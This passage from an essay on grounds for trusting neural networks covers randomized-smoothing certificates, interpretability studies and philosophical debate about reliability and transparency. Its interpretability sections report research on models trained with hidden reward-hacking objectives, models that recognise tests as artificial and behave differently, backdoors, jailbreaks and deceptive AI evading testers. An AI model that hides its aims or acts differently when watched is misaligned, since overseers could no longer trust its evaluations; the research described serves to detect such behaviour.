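2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because a class may lead in the first sample partly by chance, so reusing those votes would overstate its probability. If the chosen class gets 99,100 of the 100,000 fresh votes, the lower bound is just above 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is again about 1.16.

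Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, pA might be slightly below 1. If it were below α^(1/n), the chance of n agreeing votes would be less than α, so α^(1/n) is the best available lower bound. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the limits are:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA if all agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
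| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Raising σ to reach larger radii takes less computation, but the extra noise hides more of the picture and reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the limit for the chosen σ.

### What the certificate covers

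The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may still have adversarial examples very close to x, so a firm that certifies g and then deploys f without the noise and the vote has no guarantee.

Even a firm that deploys g can only estimate its output, because g(x) is also defined by exact probabilities. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and abstains if the lead is too small to be statistically reliable. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an input, even within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is almost tied.

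Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, running the procedure on 1,000 inputs produces at most one false certificate on average. This holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs, provided the attacker can't predict the noise. However, someone who can resubmit the same input thousands of times may eventually obtain a false certificate. Reducing α to one in a million limits the chance of any false certificate among 1,000 to 0.1%, and lowers the largest radius in the table for 100,000 copies only from 1.91 to 1.82. These figures are for exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

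Someone who wants to base trust on proof would probably accept an error rate this small and explicit in most uses. The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. Each certificate requires 100,100 forward passes, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network needs one. In 2019 this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture on one GPU. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation set to save time. A prediction without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies.

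### Removing the noise first

A network trained only on clean pictures classifies noisy ones badly, so the vote is close and the certified radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy pictures. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

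Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so they already know how to denoise at many noise levels. In training, such a model receives pictures of the form

√a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. Multiplying a picture with noise of standard deviation σ by √a gives the same form if σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, measured on the diffusion model's own brightness scale, a is 0.8. The method scales the noisy picture, asks the diffusion model for its estimate of the clean picture and passes that estimate to the classifier.

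The diffusion model runs only once per noisy copy, although generating a picture usually takes hundreds of steps. A single step saves time and gives higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that extra steps can only destroy information about the original, since each adds new noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests denoising in several steps and finds that additional steps introduce more variance.

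With 10,000 noisy copies per picture, the method certified 71.1% of ImageNet test pictures at an l-2 radius of 0.5, up from a previous best of 57%. It needed no new training, but its classifier had been trained on extra data that the earlier methods did not use. It was also less successful at large radii, certifying 13.1% at a radius of 3, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

One weakness is that the denoiser can turn a noisy picture into a clean picture of something else. Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, 2024) use the classifier's confidence to identify these hallucinated pictures while fine-tuning the classifier on denoised ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) search for noise that makes the denoised picture especially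 hard to classify, then train the classifier on those pictures. They claim the best certified accuracy so far.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy pictures, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 500 |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
| Diffusion denoiser and training on hard noise, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 100 |

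The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points and does not establish an improvement on 71.1%. The training probably does help, since at all six radii tested, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 1 to 7 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning on denoised pictures. But the size of the gain is uncertain until someone repeats the test on more pictures.

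### A different noise level for each picture

The table also makes the methods look better than they would in use, because researchers pick the best σ for each radius, while a user has to choose one σ in advance. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the system choose σ separately for each picture.

This can invalidate the certificate if the attacker's change to the picture also changes the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues therefore smooth and certify the network that chooses σ as well, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. For example, if the choice of σ is stable within 0.9 and the class within 1.16, the final radius is 0.9. The total error probability is at most the sum of the two, so allowing each part 0.05% keeps the total within 0.1%. Certification time on one GPU rose from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per input. The proofs have also been formalised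 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The system certified 60.6% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% and 17.1% at the first two radii over the previous best method of this kind, equal to 4.8 and 7 percentage points. At a radius of 2, the earlier method did better, certifying 25.2%.

A single noise level of σ = 0.5 did better still at small radii, with 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. It certified nothing at radius 2, because 10,000 samples limit it to a radius of 1.60. Choosing σ for each picture therefore mainly helps someone who needs certificates over a wide range of radii.

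### Why large images are a problem

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an l-2 ball, but many applications need an l-infinity guarantee. If each of an input's d numbers changes by e, the l-2 distance is e × √d. A certified l-2 radius of R therefore gives an l-infinity radius of only R/√d.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so an l-2 radius of 0.5 covers an l-infinity radius of 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures at that l-2 radius after fine-tuning, which implies at least 65.5% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. This is about one point above the best bound-based result in the previous section, but their classifier was pretrained on far more data. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which requires an l-2 radius of 1.74, the methods in the previous section do better. They certified 35% to 40%, while Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% at an l-2 radius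 of 1.75.

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so √d is 388. The radius of 1.16 from the worked example covers a change of only three quarters of a grey level in every number. Covering 8 grey levels would need an l-2 radius of 12.2. Even with pA = 0.99, this would require a σ of about 5.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which would leave almost nothing of the picture visible.

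Other noise distributions do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel. It proves that the certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for fixed σ and vote shares. The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixels. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ × √d, while an attacker who adds e to every pixel moves the sum by e × d, which is larger once e exceeds σ/√d. For uniform noise, the limit shrinks faster, as 1/d.

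Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for any noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier has to grow with the size of the image until it hides the content. Because both results concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier, they don't rule out a better certificate that also uses what is known about a particular network, but such a certificate would give up smoothing's main advantage.

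Researchers disagree about whether l-2 certificates also shrink as the input dimension d grows. The formula for R does not contain d, so any decline must come from the noise a picture can tolerate or from the votes. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution pictures tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on the l-2 radius that falls as 1/√d. The paper's remedy is to split each picture into two smaller ones and smooth them separately.

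### Other kinds of noise

The argument behind smoothing works for any noise whose distribution changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out this general form, which includes discrete noise. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise, to get guarantees for l-1 distance.

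For l-0 distance, where an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, the noise can hide pixels. Suppose each vote uses a random 10% of the pixels and the top class gets 90% of the votes. A changed pixel can affect only the votes in which it is visible, so it lowers the top class's share by at most 10 percentage points. With three changed pixels, the top class keeps at least 60% of the votes and the output stays the same. Four could reduce its share to 50%, so the proof covers at most three. Researchers have similarly adapted the method to rotated images and to text.

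### Certifying many outputs together

Some networks produce many outputs from one input, such as a segmentation network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car or pedestrian. Certifying each label separately and counting the successes is too pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can use a different altered picture against each label, when a real attacker has to choose one picture for all of them.

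*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) takes advantage of this by using different noise for each output. Nearby pixels usually matter most for a label, so they get little noise, while distant parts of the picture get more. Each output's certificate therefore covers larger changes far away than close by.

Suppose a picture has one output for its left half and one for its right. For each output, σ is 0.5 in its own half and 1 in the other, and the top class has 97.7% of the votes, so Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2. Let L and R be the sums of the squared changes in the left and right halves. Dividing each by the square of its σ gives the conditions under which the outputs are certainly robust:

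left output: 4L + R < 4

right output: L + 4R < 4.

An attacker with an l-2 radius of 1.1 can make L + R at most 1.21. Setting L to 1 violates the first condition and setting R to 1 violates the second, so checking each output separately guarantees neither. To violate both at once, the attacker would need 5L + 5R to be at least 8, which means L + R must be at least 1.6. That is more than 1.21, so at least one output is safe.

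With the same noise everywhere, both conditions would depend only on L + R, and one change could violate both. The method therefore helps only if each output depends mainly on its own part of the input. With thousands of outputs, finding the attacker's best split requires solving a large mixed-integer program. Schuchardt and colleagues shrink the program by grouping outputs and pixels into grid cells. They then relax it to a linear program, which may lower the number of outputs they certify but never raise it. They report both higher accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods on image segmentation and on labelling the nodes of a graph.

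## The view that trust should rest on understanding the mechanism

A certificate covers only the property that somebody chose to check. The certificates for Lorenz and colleagues' backdoored digit network were valid, but a buyer would have had to suspect a white square in the corner to find the backdoor by certification. Somebody who could trace how the network computes its answers might instead have come across neurons that respond to the square and wondered what they were for.

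People who want trust to rest on an understood mechanism expect many serious failures to be of this kind. They also point out that a certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, and that test results are evidence mainly about inputs like the ones tested. Knowing the algorithm lets people predict what a system will do on other inputs too. For example, anyone who knows how a pocket calculator's adding circuit works can predict its answers to sums that nobody has tried.

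Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the argument to language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can now discover a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules, only by trying it. Amodei thinks that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically. He adds that firms keep these models out of many safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour.

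The argument is strongest for a system that might deceive its testers. Such a system could give the answers its testers hope for, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) calls this reasoning simple and compelling, and says he used to accept its conclusion.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers usually start by looking for features, which are patterns in a network's internal values (its activations) that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curved stroke or the Golden Gate Bridge. Single neurons often don't match single features, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons and use the same neuron for several features. This is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations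 as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

The next step is to propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. A neuron that is active whenever a 7 has a crossbar may still play no part in the output, so researchers have to test the circuit by changing neurons' values. They can ablate a neuron, setting its value to zero or to its average, or patch it, replacing its value with the one it takes on a different input. If the proposed circuit is right, the output should change when they alter its parts and stay much the same when they alter anything else.

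Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that, to be valid, such an account must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain from input to output, and yield predictions that could turn out false.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network in unusual detail. Its task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 and 70 add up to 130, so the answer is 17. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons. It scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers.

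They claim that the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a as an angle of 360° × k × a/113. Adding two angles then does the arithmetic, because full turns make no difference. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

For each candidate answer c, it computes

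cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/113),

which equals 1 when c is correct.

One frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the answers 9 and 25 to the sum 60 + 70 would both score 0.998, against 1 for the correct 17. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If the five had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.6. The score depends only on a + b − c, so the margin of 2.4 would be the same for all 12,769 pairs, and one short calculation would cover them all. Supporters of this view have this kind of coverage in mind.

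To test the account, Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured its loss, which was originally 0.00000024.

| Intervention | Expected if the account is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | Little change | Loss rises by 3% |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Harm | Loss rises significantly |
| Remove all the other frequencies from the scores | Little harm | Loss falls by 70% |
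| Keep only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the scores | Little harm | Loss falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Failure | Loss rises to 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores.

The account doesn't cover the other 5%, or the 79 neurons that no single-frequency formula fits well. Removing these unexplained parts usually improved the loss, so they are probably mostly noise for this task. But they are still part of the network, so a guarantee would have to cover them.

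This network is also small enough to run on every possible input, which would establish its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. The case shows that the method can work, but not that anyone needed it to trust the network.

The analysis of training makes a better case for studying the mechanism, because it revealed a change that standard measures of performance did not show. The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but failed on new pairs until much later, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, neither the training loss nor the test loss moved much. But Nanda and colleagues also measured the training loss with the five frequencies removed, and this rose steadily over the same period, so the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on rotation. However, the researchers chose the five frequencies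 by studying the finished network, and they concede that they could not have predicted when the sudden improvement would come.

An explanation of one network may not carry over to the next. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other primes and numbers of layers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies of the same task found different circuits when the training settings changed, and far more frequencies in simpler networks without attention, which transformers use to move information between words. The paper's goal is to find a more abstract algorithm that all these networks share. Until such results are well established, a firm that retrains a network must check its explanation again, just as it must renew its certificates.

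### Evidence from language models

Nobody has explained a whole language model in this way. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic replaced the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model with a component that imitates them using more interpretable features. For a single prompt, researchers can then graph how the features affect one another and the next word. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

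Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the largest replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next word on 50% of prompts. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the same word through different computations, so researchers still have to test each graph by intervening on the original. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what the model did with the words it attended to, but not why it attended to them.

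Another experiment in 2025 tested whether people could find a problem without knowing what to look for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

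This result gives some support to the argument from unspecified failures, but it does not show how much understanding the mechanism contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders alongside behavioural tests and searches of the training data, which an outside auditor may not get. A team succeeded by naming the objective, so the result also does not measure how much of the model's behaviour anyone had explained.

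Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps as words. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the scores of present and later words, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. Activations that point along the "spider" direction make the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point.

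For example, the researchers asked Claude models to complete a sentence giving the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed one unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

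These word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they affected the answers disproportionately. In a test on 90 prompts, the researchers split the representation of the unspoken step into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts, although that part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so on 28% of prompts, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant word directions fixed.

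Much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on these directions. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who monitored only these directions could miss a harmful behaviour that, like the continuation, doesn't depend on them.

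Gurnee and colleagues also used the method for safety audits. During some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active, a sign that the model had recognised the test as artificial. Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so a purely behavioural test would have been misleading. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to score well with flawed reward models, much like the one in the 2025 audit, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model trained to write malicious code. This is good evidence that the method can expose hidden aims, although researchers had deliberately trained both models to misbehave, which is an easier test than a model nobody suspects.

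### Doubts about how far understanding can reach

Many of the doubts come from inside the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, concludes that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before they can provide many of the hoped-for benefits.

Sparse autoencoders have been particularly disappointing, and Nanda (2025) discussed results that cast doubt on their practical value in the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*. His team at Google DeepMind had used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did better. The team largely stopped working on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models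 in favour of work it could test on practical tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

Supporters can fairly reply that a probe also looks inside the network, so its success counts in favour of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly separates criticism of particular techniques from the claim that interpretability is unhelpful, and finds little support for that claim. But a probe detects only the property that its labelled examples illustrate, and someone has to choose that property in advance. A developer who relies on probes therefore loses much of the advantage over certificates that made this view attractive.

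Nanda doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The tools have errors, nobody knows the true mechanism to measure progress against, and it is very hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed one. A sound certificate does prove a negative, but no one knows how to write down a perturbation set for deception.

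One commenter on Nanda's post proposed a way around this problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Something similar worked for modular addition, where scores improved when the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies. Language models are far from this point if the best replacement agrees with the original on only half of prompts. Another commenter estimated that researchers had explained at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they had studied. Nanda also objects that the "understood" part could still carry hidden information, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

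A more modest reply in the same discussion is that it would be enough to know whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, without a complete inventory of the model's circuits. This requires much less of interpretability, but it assumes that the measurement stays accurate as models become more capable.

Nanda still recommends investing in interpretability. He argues that testing a system from the outside has equally deep problems, so it would be unfair to demand near-certainty from one method and not the other. He would use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because it can catch failures that the others miss.

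## The view that tested reliability is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can reasonably trust a system whose workings they don't understand. Shen's examples are doctors, who use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients with a new pacemaker, who check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. On this view, good performance in tests and in use is enough to justify trusting a neural network. A proof or an explanation of how the network works may help but isn't required.

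### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a philosophical version of this view for computer simulations. They start from a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. Most large computations are essentially opaque, because nobody could check every step in a lifetime. If justified belief required checking every step, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of their own simulations.

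Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, which adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares a good espresso from a reliable machine with an equally good one that an unreliable machine made by luck. Only the first gives a reason to expect the next cup to be good. Similarly, a researcher can justifiably believe a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

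Goldman doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons, which can come from four sources:

- Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that several differently built models share. (This is unrelated to local robustness.)
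- The method's history shows where it has succeeded and failed.
- Experts can judge the results, although Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Each source needs its own evidence of reliability, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the account to medicine. Durán and Jongsma argue that if an opaque program reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, hospital staff are justified in believing its results. But a justified belief doesn't determine what to do. When an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to stay involved in every decision.

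Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. The tool that explains an algorithm is usually opaque too, so its user needs a reason to believe the explanation. But by their own standard, a good track record would supply that reason. Researchers could trust a tool without inspecting its code if it kept correctly predicting what happens when they alter parts of a network. The argument therefore shows only that explanations need testing. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

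### The comparison with medicines

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares opaque algorithms with medicines that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists only worked out how it relieves pain in the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

The argument from such cases has two premises: evidence of benefit can justify a treatment that nobody can explain, and algorithms should not have to meet a higher standard than treatments. Anyone who accepts both should accept a well-tested black box.

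The first premise is hard to deny. The second depends on how similar drugs and networks are, and they differ in important ways. A slightly larger dose of a drug usually has a slightly larger effect, whereas an imperceptible change to a picture can reverse a network's answer. Networks also face attackers who choose inputs to make them fail, which drugs do not. Medicine has safeguards beyond the initial trial, since regulators approve drugs for particular conditions and collect reports of side effects afterwards. The comparison is therefore a better argument for trusting a network under similar controls than for trusting a test score alone.

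### Shen's argument from access

Shen defines an AI system as a function that always returns the same output for the same input, with any random seed counted as part of the input. He adopts Jacovi and colleagues' idea that trust concerns a contract, and specifies a contract by its tasks, its distribution of inputs and its criterion for success. Trusting the system then means judging how likely it is to meet the contract. Shen distinguishes four levels of access:

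| Level | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the person doesn't know the system exists |
| 1 | Run the system in a limited way |
| 2 | Run it on any input at will, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand how it reaches its outputs |

His main argument is that a contract concerns only behaviour, and a person with level 2 access can observe the system's behaviour on any input. He concludes that level 2 is enough to evaluate trust, without the understanding that level 3 adds.

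This is true in principle, but it assumes unlimited testing. If the contract covers every picture within one grey level of a given digit, nobody could run the network on all of them. Shen acknowledges that turning level 2 access into trust may take enormous effort.

Shen also claims that understanding a system is not enough and that running it is necessary. He states this without qualification in his title, but in the text he limits it to "many real problems" and concedes that a programmer can trust a simple program by reading it. He supports the claim with a theorem by Henry Rice, which he takes to show that some questions about programs cannot be answered without running them. But Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding such questions, including running the program, because it might never stop. The theorem is also no obstacle for ordinary ReLU networks, whose local robustness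 a complete verifier can decide given enough time.

Shen does see uses for interpretability, especially in finding faults. If an analysis shows that a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture, people can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. Understanding can also help when people have not yet defined their contract. However, he cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box that performed better.

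### The case for transparency

von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. Part of this disagreement may be about the word. Some philosophers apply "trust" only to agents who can have a person's interests at heart. In that sense no test could make a network trustworthy, but neither could a proof or a circuit diagram. The disagreement that matters here is about when reliance on a network is justified.

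In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato argues that statistics alone cannot establish reliability. He reasons that every estimate of error depends on assumptions, for instance about how future data will resemble past data. He adds that data alone cannot confirm these assumptions, because infinitely many models fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. He concludes that people have to judge whether the assumptions are plausible, which they can do only if the model is simple enough to interpret.

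In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a trained deep network offers none of the familiar grounds for relying on instruments, simulations or experts, and that its test record is not enough either. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding optics because a stable physical process connected the image to the sky. Scientists rely on a simulation because they know the principles behind its equations and methods, and on an expert because the expert has reasons that other experts can examine. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but thinks that philosophers need a new account of why.

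Duede draws on Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency. Algorithmic transparency is knowing the high-level rules a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowing what the program did on a particular occasion. Nobody can follow every operation in a large simulation, but Duede considers this acceptable because people can inspect its rules and code. People can read a trained network's arithmetic but don't know what rules, if any, it implements.

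Opacity matters more in some uses than in others. If a network proposes new materials and a laboratory tests each one, the test results justify accepting or rejecting the proposal. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat the network's output as a claim that they could justify only by evaluating how the network produced it. Scorzato similarly thinks people need to assess the network's own reliability when an independent check is impractical, as in safety-critical systems that respond in real time.

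Both sides agree that tests show how a network performs on inputs like the ones tested, but they disagree about what justifies extending that conclusion to other inputs. Reliabilists think more varied testing and a longer record can justify this, while Scorzato thinks people must also understand the model.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

The tests can be strong evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how strong. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

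p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the network works.

Whether a failure rate of 0.03% is good enough depends on the use. A network that handles a million inputs a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate. To reduce the bound to one failure in a billion inputs, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

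The bound also requires that nobody used the test inputs to choose the network, a condition that Grote, Genin and Sullivan call crucial in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Suppose a developer tries 20 networks that each fail on 0.03% of inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who reports only that network's result makes the network look more reliable than it is.

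Duede also urges caution because rare events are much more common in many real domains than a bell curve would suggest. This doesn't invalidate the 3/n bound, which holds for any distribution as long as the tests are independent draws from it. It matters more for the harm from failures, because one very harmful failure can outweigh thousands of minor ones.

### When someone else chooses the inputs

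The bound applies to inputs drawn at random, so it doesn't limit how often a network fails when an attacker chooses them. Suppose a classifier labels a 784-pixel picture "light" if the sum of its pixels exceeds a threshold, and the sum for one picture is 14 above that threshold. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the standard deviation of the change in the sum is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The label changes only if the sum falls by at least 14, which is five standard deviations, so the chance is less than one in a million. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly find no failure. But an attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.1 reduces the sum by 78.4 and changes the label.

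A shift in the inputs can make the bound wrong even without an attacker. Suppose a sign reader passes 10,000 tests on clear signs, but snow covers 5% of the signs it is later given. If it misreads a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, more than 30 times the bound. Grote and colleagues note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. They also describe networks that learned to classify diseases from notes in the margins of medical images, a shortcut that fails when another hospital marks its images differently.

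Testers may not think of the relevant inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified an apple with a label reading "phone" stuck on it as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this, and that researchers explained it by finding neurons that respond to both pictures and text. A few tests with labelled fruit would have revealed the fault, but only if somebody had thought to run them.

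### How reliabilists respond

Reliabilists can answer that responsible testing continues after release. Shen recommends testing a network on data from its actual use, assuming that it has learned shortcuts until evidence suggests otherwise, and telling users about its limits. Durán and Jongsma note that the same medical system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another, so a good record at one is not enough for the next. Grote and colleagues add that standard tests of a model don't show whether doctors make better decisions with it, and that finding out would ideally take a randomised trial.

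Monitoring can detect a shift fairly quickly. If the failure rate rises to 1%, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 300 uses. But somebody has to recognise the failure, which may take years if the network predicts cancer. Monitoring is also little help when the first failure is a catastrophe, or when an attacker can repeat a successful input before anyone responds. Restricting who can submit inputs is a better defence against an attacker, though a public service cannot restrict access very much.

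Grote and colleagues raise a problem with relying on experts and a history of use. Both depend on the field having settled standards for using a model, and a new model can disrupt those standards. Courts, for example, have no agreed rule for how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore depend on some of the confidence it is supposed to provide.

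### Certificates as evidence of reliability

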